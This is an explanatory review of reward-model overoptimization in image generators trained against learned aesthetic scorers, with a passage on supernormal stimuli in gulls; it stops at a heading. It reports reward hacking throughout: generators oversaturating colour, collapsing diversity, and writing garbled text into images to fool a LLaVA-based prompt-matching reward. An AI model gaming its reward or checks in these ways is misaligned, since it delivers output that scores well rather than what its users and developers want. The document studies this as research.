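# Supernormal Stimuli and the Overoptimization of Learned Aesthetic Scorers

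## How aesthetic scorers are built and how generators are trained against them

An aesthetic scorer is a neural network that takes an image or a text and returns a number for how good it looks or reads. It learns from people's ratings of examples or their choices between them. Machine-learning papers often call the scorer a reward model. Developers use the score to filter training data for generators, the models that make images and texts, to select the best of several outputs, and to train generators directly to score higher. Many of the resulting images have the glossy textures, strong color, blurred backgrounds and waxy skin that users call the AI look.

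The blog post *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) compares pictures from two image generators. The blogger gave the language model Claude an old photograph of himself, had it write a one-paragraph description, and fed that description to both generators. The picture from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had shiny, overly smooth skin and a heavily blurred background. He saw no sign of the AI look in the picture from FLUX.1 Krea, a generator whose developers set out to avoid it. The blur is weak evidence because the description specified a shallow depth of field and soft bokeh (background blur), but it did not specify shiny, overly smooth skin.

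One person's impression of one photograph is weak evidence, but the developers also recognize the pattern. In Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the company behind the FLUX generators calls oversaturated textures a known issue in the field and presents its new model, made with the startup Krea, as a way past it. The model came out on 31 July 2025, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*. A Krea developer answering questions on the forum Hacker News said the AI look had been the biggest complaint about the earlier FLUX.1 models. In the same thread, Krea's team compared FLUX's plastic texture and blurry backgrounds to reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting a fault in the scorer, without improving what the developers meant it to measure.

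People's complaints about these images are puzzling, because the generator was trained to make images that would score highly with human judges. The generator may be exploiting the scorer's errors. Or people may really prefer the glossy picture, at least in a quick choice between two, much as a gull chick pecks harder at a painted rod than at its parent's bill. The question is whether strong optimization against a learned score regularly departs from what people like, and in what sense of "like".

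### From judgments to a score

Developers collect judgments in two forms. They ask people to rate an image on a scale, or they show two images made from the same prompt and ask which is better. Ratings are easy to fit, since the network just learns to predict the number that people gave. Choices need some way of getting from "A beat B" to a number for each image, and the usual way is the Bradley-Terry model. Each image x gets a score r(x), and the chance that a person who sees both images picks x₁ over x₂ is

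$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x_1) - r(x_2))}}$$

Suppose 73 of 100 people choose image A over image B, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(73/27), or about 1. If B beats image C by the same margin, A scores about 2 points above C, and the model predicts that 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, of people would choose A over C, although nobody compared them. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the sum of −log P over the choices people made, where P is the probability the model assigned to each choice. At a gap of 1, a choice of the higher-scored image adds 0.31 to the sum, and a choice of the lower-scored image adds 1.31.

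The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the scale has no fixed zero and no mark for "good enough". The formula also can't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a sharp split in opinion. A gap of 1 fits a group in which everyone leans slightly towards A, and it fits equally well if 73% love A and 27% can't stand it. The data constrain the score only for the kinds of images that people saw, so the score for any image unlike those is an extrapolation.

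### The main scorers

The LAION aesthetic predictor is the oldest and simplest of the widely used scorers. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes how LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, built the predictor from people's 1-to-10 ratings of how much they liked an image. LAION trained the current version on about 176,000 rated AI-generated images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs from a photo-contest site. The predictor scores an image from its CLIP embedding alone, without using the prompt. CLIP is an OpenAI model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers, so that an image's numbers are close to those of captions that fit it.

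The score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Schuhmann tried more flexible networks, and some of them predicted the ratings slightly better, but he kept the linear one because its ranking of web images looked best to his team. The programming library behind IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* has five layers in its version, but with the nonlinear steps between them switched off, so the five collapse into one weighted sum. This means that there is a single direction in CLIP's space that counts as "more aesthetic". RiversHaveWings (2021), a pseudonymous programmer, had already found such a direction by regressing photo ratings on CLIP embeddings, and used it to push generated images towards higher "aestheticness". A linear score has no middle value at which it peaks. It goes on rising until the embedding points exactly along the favored direction. (CLIP's own mapping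 from pixels to embeddings is not linear, so the score may still peak at some level of saturation or blur. But nothing in the scorer's design puts that peak where people's liking peaks.)

For *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran this predictor on about 330,000 artworks. Among paintings on the site WikiArt, cityscapes had a median score of 5.97 and abstract paintings 4.94, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) cites their conclusion that the predictor comes closer to measuring photorealism than aesthetic quality. Krea's developers, quoted in *The Rise of Opinionated Models*, found it biased towards pictures of women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. The last three traits come close to describing the AI look.

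Later scorers take the prompt into account. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app in which users typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the loser. They used more than 500,000 of these choices to train PickScore, a version of CLIP whose score is the inner product of the prompt and image embeddings, times a constant. The training formula is equivalent to Bradley-Terry, with a tie counting as half a win for each image. *Human Preference Score* (2023) also trains a version of CLIP, moving the prompt's embedding towards that of the image users chose and away from those of the images they passed over. Its score is 100 times the cosine similarity of the prompt and image embeddings. Its successor, HPSv2, is also based on CLIP and was trained on about 798,000 choices. ImageReward is based on BLIP, another model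 of images and text, and was trained on 137,000 pairs.

Kirstain and colleagues report that PickScore predicts people's choices on the Pick-a-Pic test set with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human judges and 56.8% for random guessing (their rule gives half credit around ties). They call this superhuman, which is true in a limited sense, because the judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers and could not know what the person who typed the prompt had in mind. The LAION predictor did no better than chance on the same test. But *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports 76.8% accuracy for it on a different test set, almost as high as the 78.1% rate at which one person's choices match another's. A likely reason is that the images in the second set come from a much wider range of sources, so people's choices often depend on overall polish, which a scorer can judge without reading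 the prompt. Whatever the reason, a scorer's accuracy on one set of images does not necessarily carry over to another.

The newest scorers build on vision-language models, which are large language models that also take images as input. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) starts from Qwen2-VL and adds a small network that outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve of scores instead of a single score. The probability that one image beats another is the Bradley-Terry formula averaged over both images' curves, so the scorer need not be confident when people disagree about a pair. The training data contain 1.17 million comparisons and include real photographs to mark the upper end of quality. Ma and colleagues chose these by running an aesthetic predictor over images from the web and keeping the top 10% in each category. If that predictor favours soft, bright pictures, the new scorer may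 well have learned some of the same bias from the photographs.

### Four ways to optimize

The mildest way to use a scorer is to filter the training data. LAION's predictor scored 2.37 billion captioned web images. About 600 million scored 5 or higher, and the first Stable Diffusion, an early and influential open generator, was trained on that subset. Raising the cutoff to 6.5 leaves only 625,000, or roughly one in 3,800 of the original images. The generator learns from data with the low-scoring images removed, but it is not trained against the score itself.

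A developer can also leave the generator unchanged, draw n images for a prompt, and keep the one with the highest score. This can shift the output only so far, since no image becomes more than n times as likely as it was before. Kirstain and colleagues produced candidates by varying the random noise and adding stock phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. Human raters preferred PickScore's selection to the plain generator's output 71.4% of the time, and to the aesthetic predictor's selection 85.1% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these figures suggest that raters would prefer the plain output to the aesthetic predictor's selection about 70% of the time. This is only an estimate, since the study did not test that comparison, and the predictor may have done worse because it chose images that didn't match the prompt. Still, it suggests that selecting with a poor scorer can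 give worse results than not selecting at all.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. In a common version, the generator makes several images for one prompt, the scorer rates each, and an update makes the above-average images more likely and the others less likely. Over many prompts, these updates can lead the generator to produce images it would almost never have made at the start. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe a 2026 pipeline that works this way. To score aesthetics, they considered a vision-language model that compares two images and picks the better one, but chose a Bradley-Terry scorer because it gave the best quality for the resources it required. They found that rewarding only aesthetics and prompt-following could produce pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs, so they trained a separate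 scorer to catch such errors. Before this stage, they use a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generator on pairs of preferred and rejected images without a scorer.

Lee and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on a small hand-picked set of images was particularly helpful against problems of high saturation and texture in earlier versions of the model. This fine-tuning comes before the preference and reinforcement-learning stages, so some of the oversaturation in this pipeline was there before training against a scorer began, and the scorer can't have been the only cause of this part of the AI look.

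The most direct method trains the generator using the scorer's gradient. A scorer is a differentiable function of the image, so a developer can compute which small change to each pixel would raise the score, then use this to update the generator's weights. These generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. Propagating the gradient back through all the steps takes a lot of memory, so a method named DRaFT uses only the last few, or just the last one. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, note that training with the gradient needs far fewer samples than reinforcement learning. It also makes small faults in the scorer easier to exploit, since the gradient points towards any change that raises the score, including changes that do so only because of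 a fault.

### What the optimum looks like

Reinforcement learning and gradient training have no built-in limit like the factor of n, so developers often add a KL penalty, which charges the generator for moving away from its starting distribution. Write p₀ for the distribution of outputs before training and p for the distribution after it. The KL divergence is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the new outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the generator favors outputs that used to be rare. For a given prompt, training maximizes

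$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

where β sets the price of moving. The best possible distribution is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(x) and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z − β KL(p‖p*). Only the second part depends on p, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the maximum comes when p equals p*.

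To see how much β matters, suppose a generator can make only three images for a prompt: a plain one that scores 5, a polished one that scores 6, and an extreme one that scores 7.

| | Plain (score 5) | Polished (score 6) | Extreme (score 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| β = 1 | 76.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% |
| β = 0.25 | 9.7% | 58.2% | 32.1% |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.001% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

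With a strong penalty the generator mostly shifts from plain to polished. As the penalty weakens, the polished image rises, and then it nearly vanishes too. The general rule follows from the ratio of any two outputs,

$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(y)} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(y)}\,e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\beta}$$

If x scores even slightly higher than y, the exponential goes to infinity as β goes to zero, so it outweighs any higher probability y had under p₀. In the limit, the top-scoring output has all of the probability, or shares it with any outputs that tie exactly. An output with zero probability under p₀ stays at zero for any positive β.

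Jena and colleagues prove the same thing for training with no penalty, and conclude that reward hacking is unavoidable and does not come from deficiencies in the scorer. That conclusion depends on their using "reward hacking" to mean the loss of variety in a generator's outputs, which is better called diversity collapse. Their proof is correct and shows that diversity collapse would happen even with a perfect scorer, but not that the one surviving image would be bad or have the AI look. The proof also describes an ideal endpoint. Real training stops early, and the generator's structure limits which distributions it can reach, although Jena and colleagues still saw severe collapse in practice.

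β is hard to set. The KL term has no exact formula for diffusion models, so developers use an upper bound, which they compute by summing the squared differences between the new generator's noise predictions and the original's at each step. Jena and colleagues found that a penalty weight of 10 gave good images from SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, while the older version 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. There is therefore no standard weight at which optimization counts as moderate.

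### Three kinds of high-scoring output

Whether the highest-scoring image is good depends on how the score relates to people's judgments. We can compare a picture before and after training has raised its score.

Training a generator against an aesthetic scorer can produce a real improvement. For example, a generator that used to draw six fingers on a hand may now draw five, and people prefer the new picture, in which no feature goes beyond its ordinary range. Training can also exaggerate a feature, such as by pushing colors well past anything in an ordinary photograph. If people who see both versions prefer the stronger colors, this is shared exaggeration. The scorer and people both rank the exaggerated picture first, so the scorer has made no mistake about the choices it learned to predict. If people prefer the weaker colors, the exaggeration is scorer-only. Biologists call an exaggerated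 stimulus supernormal when it draws a stronger response than the natural one. A shared exaggeration is supernormal for both people and the scorer, while a scorer-only exaggeration is supernormal only for the scorer.

A more accurate scorer should reduce scorer-only exaggeration. It would not reduce shared exaggeration, such as strong colors that people also prefer, and might well produce it more reliably, since it would predict that preference more exactly. Overoptimization means continuing to train against a score after higher scores stop tracking what people want. This clearly covers scorer-only exaggeration. Whether it also covers shared exaggeration depends on whether "what people want" means what they pick in a few seconds or what they would still be glad of after a hundred such pictures.

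A quick way to check whether a gain is real is to use a held-out scorer, one that plays no part in training. If the training score climbs while the held-out score falls, the gain is probably not real. But many scorers build on CLIP and learned from similar images, so they can share a fault and both give higher scores to a picture that people dislike. Even a good held-out scorer can't separate shared exaggeration from real improvement, because its score should rise in both cases. Telling those apart requires human judges, and the answer may depend on who they are and how long they look.

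It is hard to tell whether the AI look is an exaggeration that people also prefer or one that only scorers reward. Complaints about it suggest the latter, but the people who complain are not a random sample of viewers. Black Forest Labs reports that FLUX.1 Krea, the model built to avoid the look, beat earlier open models in tests of human preference and tied with FLUX1.1 [pro], one of the company's closed models. These are a company's results for its own product, and the models differ in more than their gloss, so the results are weak evidence of whether people were choosing for or against the look.

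## What happens to images as the score is pushed up

Training one generator against one scorer and following the images as the score rises is the clearest way to see what such training does. Researchers have been running experiments like this since 2023. The images tend to change in recognizable ways, and some of the changes are plainly bad. How often people dislike the results is less clear, because most of the researchers checked their images with other scorers instead of asking people.

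### From photographs to drawings

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced DDPO, a reinforcement learning method for diffusion models. They used it to train Stable Diffusion v1.4 to score higher on the LAION aesthetic predictor, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts and no KL penalty. For the prompt "wolf", the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after the predictor had rated 20,000 images. During training, the generated images changed from naturalistic pictures of animals to artistic drawings. The change carried over to animals not in the training prompts and, to a lesser degree, to household objects.

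The drawings are roughly what one would expect from the ratings, since Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artworks. The prompt "wolf" doesn't specify a photograph, so a drawing of a wolf is not a mistake. The study did not survey people, so we don't know whether someone who typed the prompt would be happier with the drawing.

The same researchers also trained the generator to make images whose JPEG files were as large as possible. A computer can measure file size exactly, so the generator had no errors in a learned scorer to exploit. It first added sharp edges and fine-grained noise, and eventually produced only noise. Optimizing an exact score can therefore still ruin images if the score doesn't measure what people want.

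The published drawings probably understate how much the images can deteriorate. For each method, Black and colleagues hand-picked the last checkpoint (a saved version of the generator) before deterioration began and showed samples from it. This is a reasonable way to show what a method can do, but it means they judged by eye where improvement ended and overoptimization began.

Training with the scorer's gradient pushes the score much higher. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, AlignProp. On a list of animals, the untrained generator averaged 5.73 on the LAION predictor, DDPO reached 7.18, and AlignProp reached 8.94. Few of the web images that LAION scored passed 6.5, so an average of 8.94 is far above the range of ordinary pictures.

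The first version of AlignProp propagated the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps, and within two epochs (passes through the training prompts) the generator was making the same image for every prompt. Propagating the gradient through a random number of steps at each update prevented this.

These scores make it hard to compare methods fairly, since a method that optimizes faster will also have pushed the score higher. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore compared images from several methods at a LAION score within 0.1 of 7, using the same random seed, in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They judged that the images from DDPO and AlignProp had converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight, while those from their own method were more varied and looked more faithful. Their method estimates a reward at every denoising step instead of only scoring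 the finished image.

The people who judged these sample images had a method to promote, so their judgment is weak evidence of how large the difference is. Comparing generators at the same score is still informative. If they can differ visibly in how much their images resemble one another, then the convergence depends partly on how the generators were trained, not only on reaching a score of 7.

### Why gains turn into losses

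The generator from the previous section that can make only three images shows how a rising score can first help and then hurt. The scorer gives the plain image 5, the polished one 6 and the extreme one 7. Suppose people agree about the plain and polished images but would give the extreme one only 3. The table shows the best possible distribution at several penalty weights. Distance here means the square root of the KL divergence from the starting distribution. (For small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its root behaves more like an ordinary distance.)

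| Penalty weight β | Distance from start | Average score | Average rating from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 5.24 | 5.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.50 | 5.37 |
| 0.25 | 1.63 | 6.22 | 4.94 |
| 0.1 | 2.62 | 7.00 | 3.01 |

The average score and people's average rating both rise while the generator is mostly shifting from plain images to polished ones. Once extreme images become common, the average score keeps rising, but people's average rating falls below its starting level.

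If people gave the extreme image 6.5 instead of 3, their average rating would keep rising down the table. That would be shared exaggeration, and no amount of training on these three images would make the average fall. A peak in the average is therefore evidence that an exaggeration is scorer-only, provided the ratings come from people.

Random error in the scorer is not enough to make image quality fall. If the errors followed a bell curve and were unrelated to quality, choosing higher-scoring images would still give better images on average, though quality would rise less than the score. Quality can fall only if some bad images score high and the generator can produce them. These images are probably unlike any that people rated, so the scorer has to extrapolate.

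Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall for text. Having people judge every stage of training would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model as the true judge. This model labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller scorers on its labels. They then optimized a language model against each small scorer while tracking the large model's score, which they called the gold score. Write d for the distance from the start and R for the gain in gold score. When they drew n answers and kept the one that the small scorer rated highest, the results fit

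$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning they fit

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how quickly optimization pays off at first, and b sets how quickly the payoff shrinks. (The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't hold right at the start.)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n selection, the gold score is highest at d = a/2b, and the whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at

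$$d = e^{a/b - 1}$$

and the gain disappears at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times. Larger small scorers gave higher peaks, but they did not remove the pattern.

Best-of-n selection moves slowly along its curve as n grows, because its KL divergence is only log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose the gold score peaked at n = 100, where the KL divergence is about 3.6. Doubling the distance would quadruple the KL divergence to about 14.5, which would take roughly 5 million candidates. A developer who keeps the best of a few dozen images is therefore unlikely to see the gold score's whole fall.

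The gold judge in this study was itself a model of text quality. The curves show that optimizing against an imperfect copy of that model eventually departs from the model itself. If the gold model gave higher scores to exaggerated text, exaggeration would count as a gain even if readers hated the results. The study is good evidence for the mechanism but much weaker evidence about where people's own liking would peak.

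Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, found a similar departure for images without training a generator. They adjusted the starting noise of a one-step FLUX generator over 500 iterations to raise the image's score on the LAION predictor. Every 100 iterations, they computed two held-out scores, HPSv2 and ImageReward. With no restriction on the noise, the LAION score rose while both held-out scores steadily fell, and the sample images showed cartoon-like artifacts.

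The held-out scores fell because the noise drifted away from the ordinary random noise that the generator had learned to turn into images. Damage to the generator can't be the cause, since its weights never changed. When Hwang and colleagues added a term that kept the noise statistically ordinary, their method got the best results on all three scores of any they compared, so a higher aesthetic score is compatible with a good image. Without that term, the easiest way to raise the score was to use unusual noise. With PickScore as the target instead, the researchers report that the version without the term soon leveled off.

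Other image studies also find that the fall in held-out scores depends on the case. In a side experiment, Black and colleagues trained on four prompts with ImageReward and used the LAION predictor as the held-out scorer. Within 25,000 rated images, they saw significant overoptimization on only one prompt, "four wolves in the park", and did not consider it severe. Zhang and colleagues compared training and held-out scores more widely and found that DDPO and AlignProp did worse than their own method. However, they count both a decline and a slow rise in the held-out score as signs of overoptimization. When the held-out score rises slowly, the images may still be improving, but by less than it appears.

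More recent scorers still have this problem. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a scorer from a diffusion model and trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against it. Over 150 training steps, PickScore rose along with the training score, and the researchers saw no obvious reward hacking in the early iterations. With much longer optimization, they saw objects that did not belong in the image and drifts in style. This fits an early rise in image quality followed by a later fall, although they relied on their own observations of the later stage rather than a human preference test.

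### Saturated color and extra limbs

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of how different scorers affect the same generator. The generator was Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that builds an image from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise. Similar failures in this model would suggest that the problem is not limited to diffusion models.

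They planned about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning under each of four reward settings. One used HPSv2, and another used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt appear in the image. A third used a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and the last combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO.

Training mostly improved whatever the reward measured. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and LAION aesthetic scores but lowered the scores from the object detector and the prompt-matching model. Training on either of those two models raised prompt-matching scores and lowered aesthetic ones. PickScore did not rise consistently under any setting, which is a problem for HPSv2 because both scorers are supposed to predict which image people will choose.

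The changes in the pictures also depended on the scorer. HPSv2 training produced vibrant backgrounds and striking colors, which became oversaturated and unrealistic. Adding the object detector did not remove the saturation. Without HPSv2, the detector and the prompt-matching model produced simpler scenes with the object in the middle. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPSv2 run because its scores began to collapse shortly afterwards. The saturated images therefore appeared before the collapse, while scores were still rising.

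All four settings also produced images with structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether scorers detect such errors, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people had labeled free of artifacts and one with artifacts. A scorer got one point for giving the clean image the higher score and half a point for a tie, so random guessing would average about 0.50 per pair.

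| Scorer | Accuracy on the 202 pairs |
|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 0.42 |
| HPSv2 | 0.53 |
| Object detector | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 |
| Artifact scorer built for the study | 0.80 |

HPSv2 performed at about chance. The LAION predictor scored the damaged image higher in 118 of 202 pairs, which is more than chance would usually produce. The images in a pair may also have differed in color or composition, so this doesn't mean that the predictor rewards extra limbs as such. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, so it mostly failed to detect the errors.

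These figures explain why training doesn't remove artifacts, but they don't show how many it adds. Hong and colleagues tracked scores from their own artifact scorer during training and found no meaningful improvement under any of the four rewards. But Janus-Pro may have made many of the same errors before training, and only a comparison with the untrained model can separate those from the errors that training added.

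The artifact score is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure used about 200 labeled examples to rewrite the question so that the score would separate clean images from damaged ones. The rewritten question includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic style. The scorer's accuracy of 0.80 was measured on the researchers' own set of images, so it may be less accurate on others.

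Adding this scorer to the reward changed the results on WISE, a benchmark in which the language model GPT-4o rates generated images. The table gives the ratings for the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

| | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
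| HPSv2 and artifact scorer | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training on HPSv2 alone raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45 on the smaller model but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.47 on the larger one. On the smaller model, then, HPSv2 seems to have brought some real improvement along with the saturated color. One possible reason for the difference is that the smaller model made more gross errors that HPSv2 could help correct, while the larger one had fewer errors to fix and more realism to lose. The study doesn't test this.

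GPT-4o gave its highest aesthetic ratings in the table to the models trained on HPSv2 alone. Adding the artifact scorer raised the realism rating a lot and lowered the aesthetic rating for both models. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic rating to less exaggerated color. Their other results for the smaller model support this explanation, because its aesthetic rating fell only when HPSv2 was part of the reward. When the reward did not include HPSv2, adding the artifact scorer raised both the realism and aesthetic ratings.

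GPT-4o rated the saturated pictures as prettier and less realistic. If people did the same, they would share the scorer's preference for exaggerated color when judging beauty, but consider it a defect when judging realism. However, GPT-4o is also a model, and it may have some of the same biases as HPSv2.

The WISE results also complicate the claim that HPSv2 training hurts the match between image and prompt. On the smaller model, GPT-4o's rating of prompt consistency rose from 0.24 to 0.30 under HPSv2, even though the object detector's score had fallen during training. On the larger model, GPT-4o's rating fell slightly, from 0.43 to 0.42. The effect on prompt fidelity therefore appears to depend on the prompts and the judge used to measure it.

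### Four kinds of effect

The changes in these experiments fall into four groups, and the groups bear differently on whether people like the result.

| Effect | Clear cases | Who or what noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | Saturated color (Hong and colleagues) | Researchers looking at samples |
| Artifacts | Duplicated limbs, merged bodies (Hong and colleagues) | Researchers, and people labeling pairs |
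| Lost prompt fidelity | Falling detector scores (Hong and colleagues), unwanted objects (Liu and colleagues) | Other scorers, and researchers looking at samples |
| Diversity collapse | One image for every prompt (Prabhudesai and colleagues), shared style and sunlight (Zhang and colleagues) | Researchers looking at samples |

Exaggeration is the effect that resembles the gull chick's response to the painted rod. Oversaturation alone does not show whether people would still prefer a picture. The same is true of the drawings that DDPO produced, if a shift towards art counts as exaggerating what the raters had rewarded.

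Artifacts are easier to judge. Hardly anyone who asks for a photograph of a hiker wants a bear's head on the hiker's shoulders, so a high score for such an image is an error. A high-scoring artifact is not a supernormal stimulus in any useful sense, because it doesn't strengthen any attractive feature.

Prompt fidelity can be lost as a side effect of the push for beauty, but a generator can also lose it by directly hacking a reward meant to measure it. In one experiment, Black and colleagues rewarded the generator when a description of the image by LLaVA, a vision-language model, matched the prompt. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. One image had the text "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and the text led LLaVA to give a matching description even though the number of turtles was wrong.

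Those experiments also show that a change in style, such as a drift towards illustration, doesn't always come from an aesthetic scorer. When Black and colleagues trained the generator to show animals riding bikes, playing chess and washing dishes, nearly all the images became more cartoon-like or artistic, although the reward measured only how well they matched the prompt. They suggest that pictures of animals doing such things are more often cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that LLaVA recognizes simple cartoons more easily.

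Diversity collapse, unlike the other effects, is visible only across a set of images. A person comparing a picture of a wolf in golden evening light with one of a duller wolf may pick the golden one every time. The problem appears when the generator's lions, ducks and goats all have the same light. People who compare two images for one prompt can't see this, so a generator could keep winning such comparisons while its users grew tired of it.

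### When people were the judges

Prabhudesai and colleagues recruited human raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected 500 responses for each question. The raters compared images that two generators made from the same prompt and said which was higher quality, or which matched the text better. The AlignProp generator in this test was trained on HPSv2.

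| AlignProp compared with | Preferred for quality | Preferred for match to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Stable Diffusion | 79.2% | 65.6% |
| ReFL, an earlier gradient method | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO | 82.4% | 63.6% |

With 500 responses, the margin of error on the 79.2% is about 4 points, so the preference for the trained generator is clear. People also thought its images matched the text better, which suggests that raising a preference score doesn't have to reduce prompt fidelity. This may be partly because HPSv2 takes the prompt into account.

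The comparison with DDPO gives a rough idea of how liking changed with the score. On new prompts, the untrained generator averaged 2.86 on the paper's HPSv2 scale, DDPO 2.93 and AlignProp 3.32. People strongly preferred AlignProp. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that they would pick DDPO over the untrained generator about 45% of the time, which is too close to even for samples of this size to separate, so DDPO's small gain in score brought no detectable gain in liking. The methods differ in other ways as well, but there is no sign here that people's preference had started to fall.

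This is the best evidence in these experiments that training against a scorer can produce images people prefer, but it has two limits. The raters judged a generator trained on HPSv2, so their answers don't apply to the animal pictures that averaged 8.94 on the LAION predictor. They also saw AlignProp at only one stage of training, so their answers can show that they preferred the trained generator to the original, but not whether they would have liked an earlier checkpoint even more.

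Held-out scorers can rate images from the whole course of training with little effort, as in Hwang and colleagues' curves, but they can't replace human judgments. The people in Hong and colleagues' study labeled artifacts, which is a different task from choosing the image they prefer. To test overoptimization directly, researchers could take checkpoints from one training run, show people images from each for the same prompts, and find where their preference peaks. If it peaked while the colors were still ordinary, only the scorer would favor the saturation. If people kept choosing the later images until extra limbs began to appear, they would favor the saturation too, at least when they choose quickly.

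## Supernormal stimuli in animals and how biologists explain them

Researchers can find where an animal's preference peaks by changing one feature in steps and recording how strongly the animal responds at each step. Biologists have run such tests since the 1940s and have found many animals that respond most strongly to something more extreme than anything they meet in nature. They still disagree about why, and their explanations differ on whether the preference is a mistake and how far it should extend.

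### Gull chicks and giant eggs

A newly hatched herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. To find out which features of the parent trigger the pecking, Tinbergen and Perdeck (1950) showed newly hatched chicks a series of slightly different model heads and compared how much they pecked at each. A long, narrow bill drew more pecks than an ordinary one. The most effective model was just a thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip, and chicks pecked at it more than at a realistic three-dimensional model of a gull's head.

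How often a gull chick pecks at a model may depend on which other models it sees. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, studied the same behavior in a related species on the island of Flat Holm. In two of her experiments, chicks saw the same plain cardboard head along with the rod and four other models. Those four each had one of the rod's features in the first experiment and three in the second. The plain head drew about twice as many pecks in the second experiment. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many attractive models raised the chicks' general level of pecking. If so, peck rates reflect a chick's state as well as its preference, and can be reliably compared only within one experiment.

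The advantage of a thin bill may not extend to every gull species. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* (1962), Hailman included an extremely long, thin bill among his models because of Tinbergen and Perdeck's result. The chicks responded significantly more to the standard bill than to a short or rounded one, but they seem to have responded no more to the long, thin bill than to the standard.

Eggs are the other classic case. Tinbergen's book *The Study of Instinct* (1951) describes an oystercatcher that chose a giant artificial egg over its own. His pupil Gerard Baerends later tested gulls on a much larger scale. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he made about 200 fake eggs, including glass, square and giant ones, and swapped them for real eggs in a colony on the island of Terschelling. No bird tried to retrieve a flat egg from beside its nest, and square eggs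 did poorly, but gulls went to great lengths to retrieve a big egg with rounded corners. The university reports that color and dots made little difference. That may be too simple, because Ross-Smith cites Baerends's work among studies that found supernormal responses to color as well as size.

The gulls preferred eggs that were too big, but not eggs that were too flat or too square, so a general preference for strange eggs does not explain their choices. Any explanation has to account for why they preferred exaggeration in some features and not others.

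### Tinbergen's corrected data

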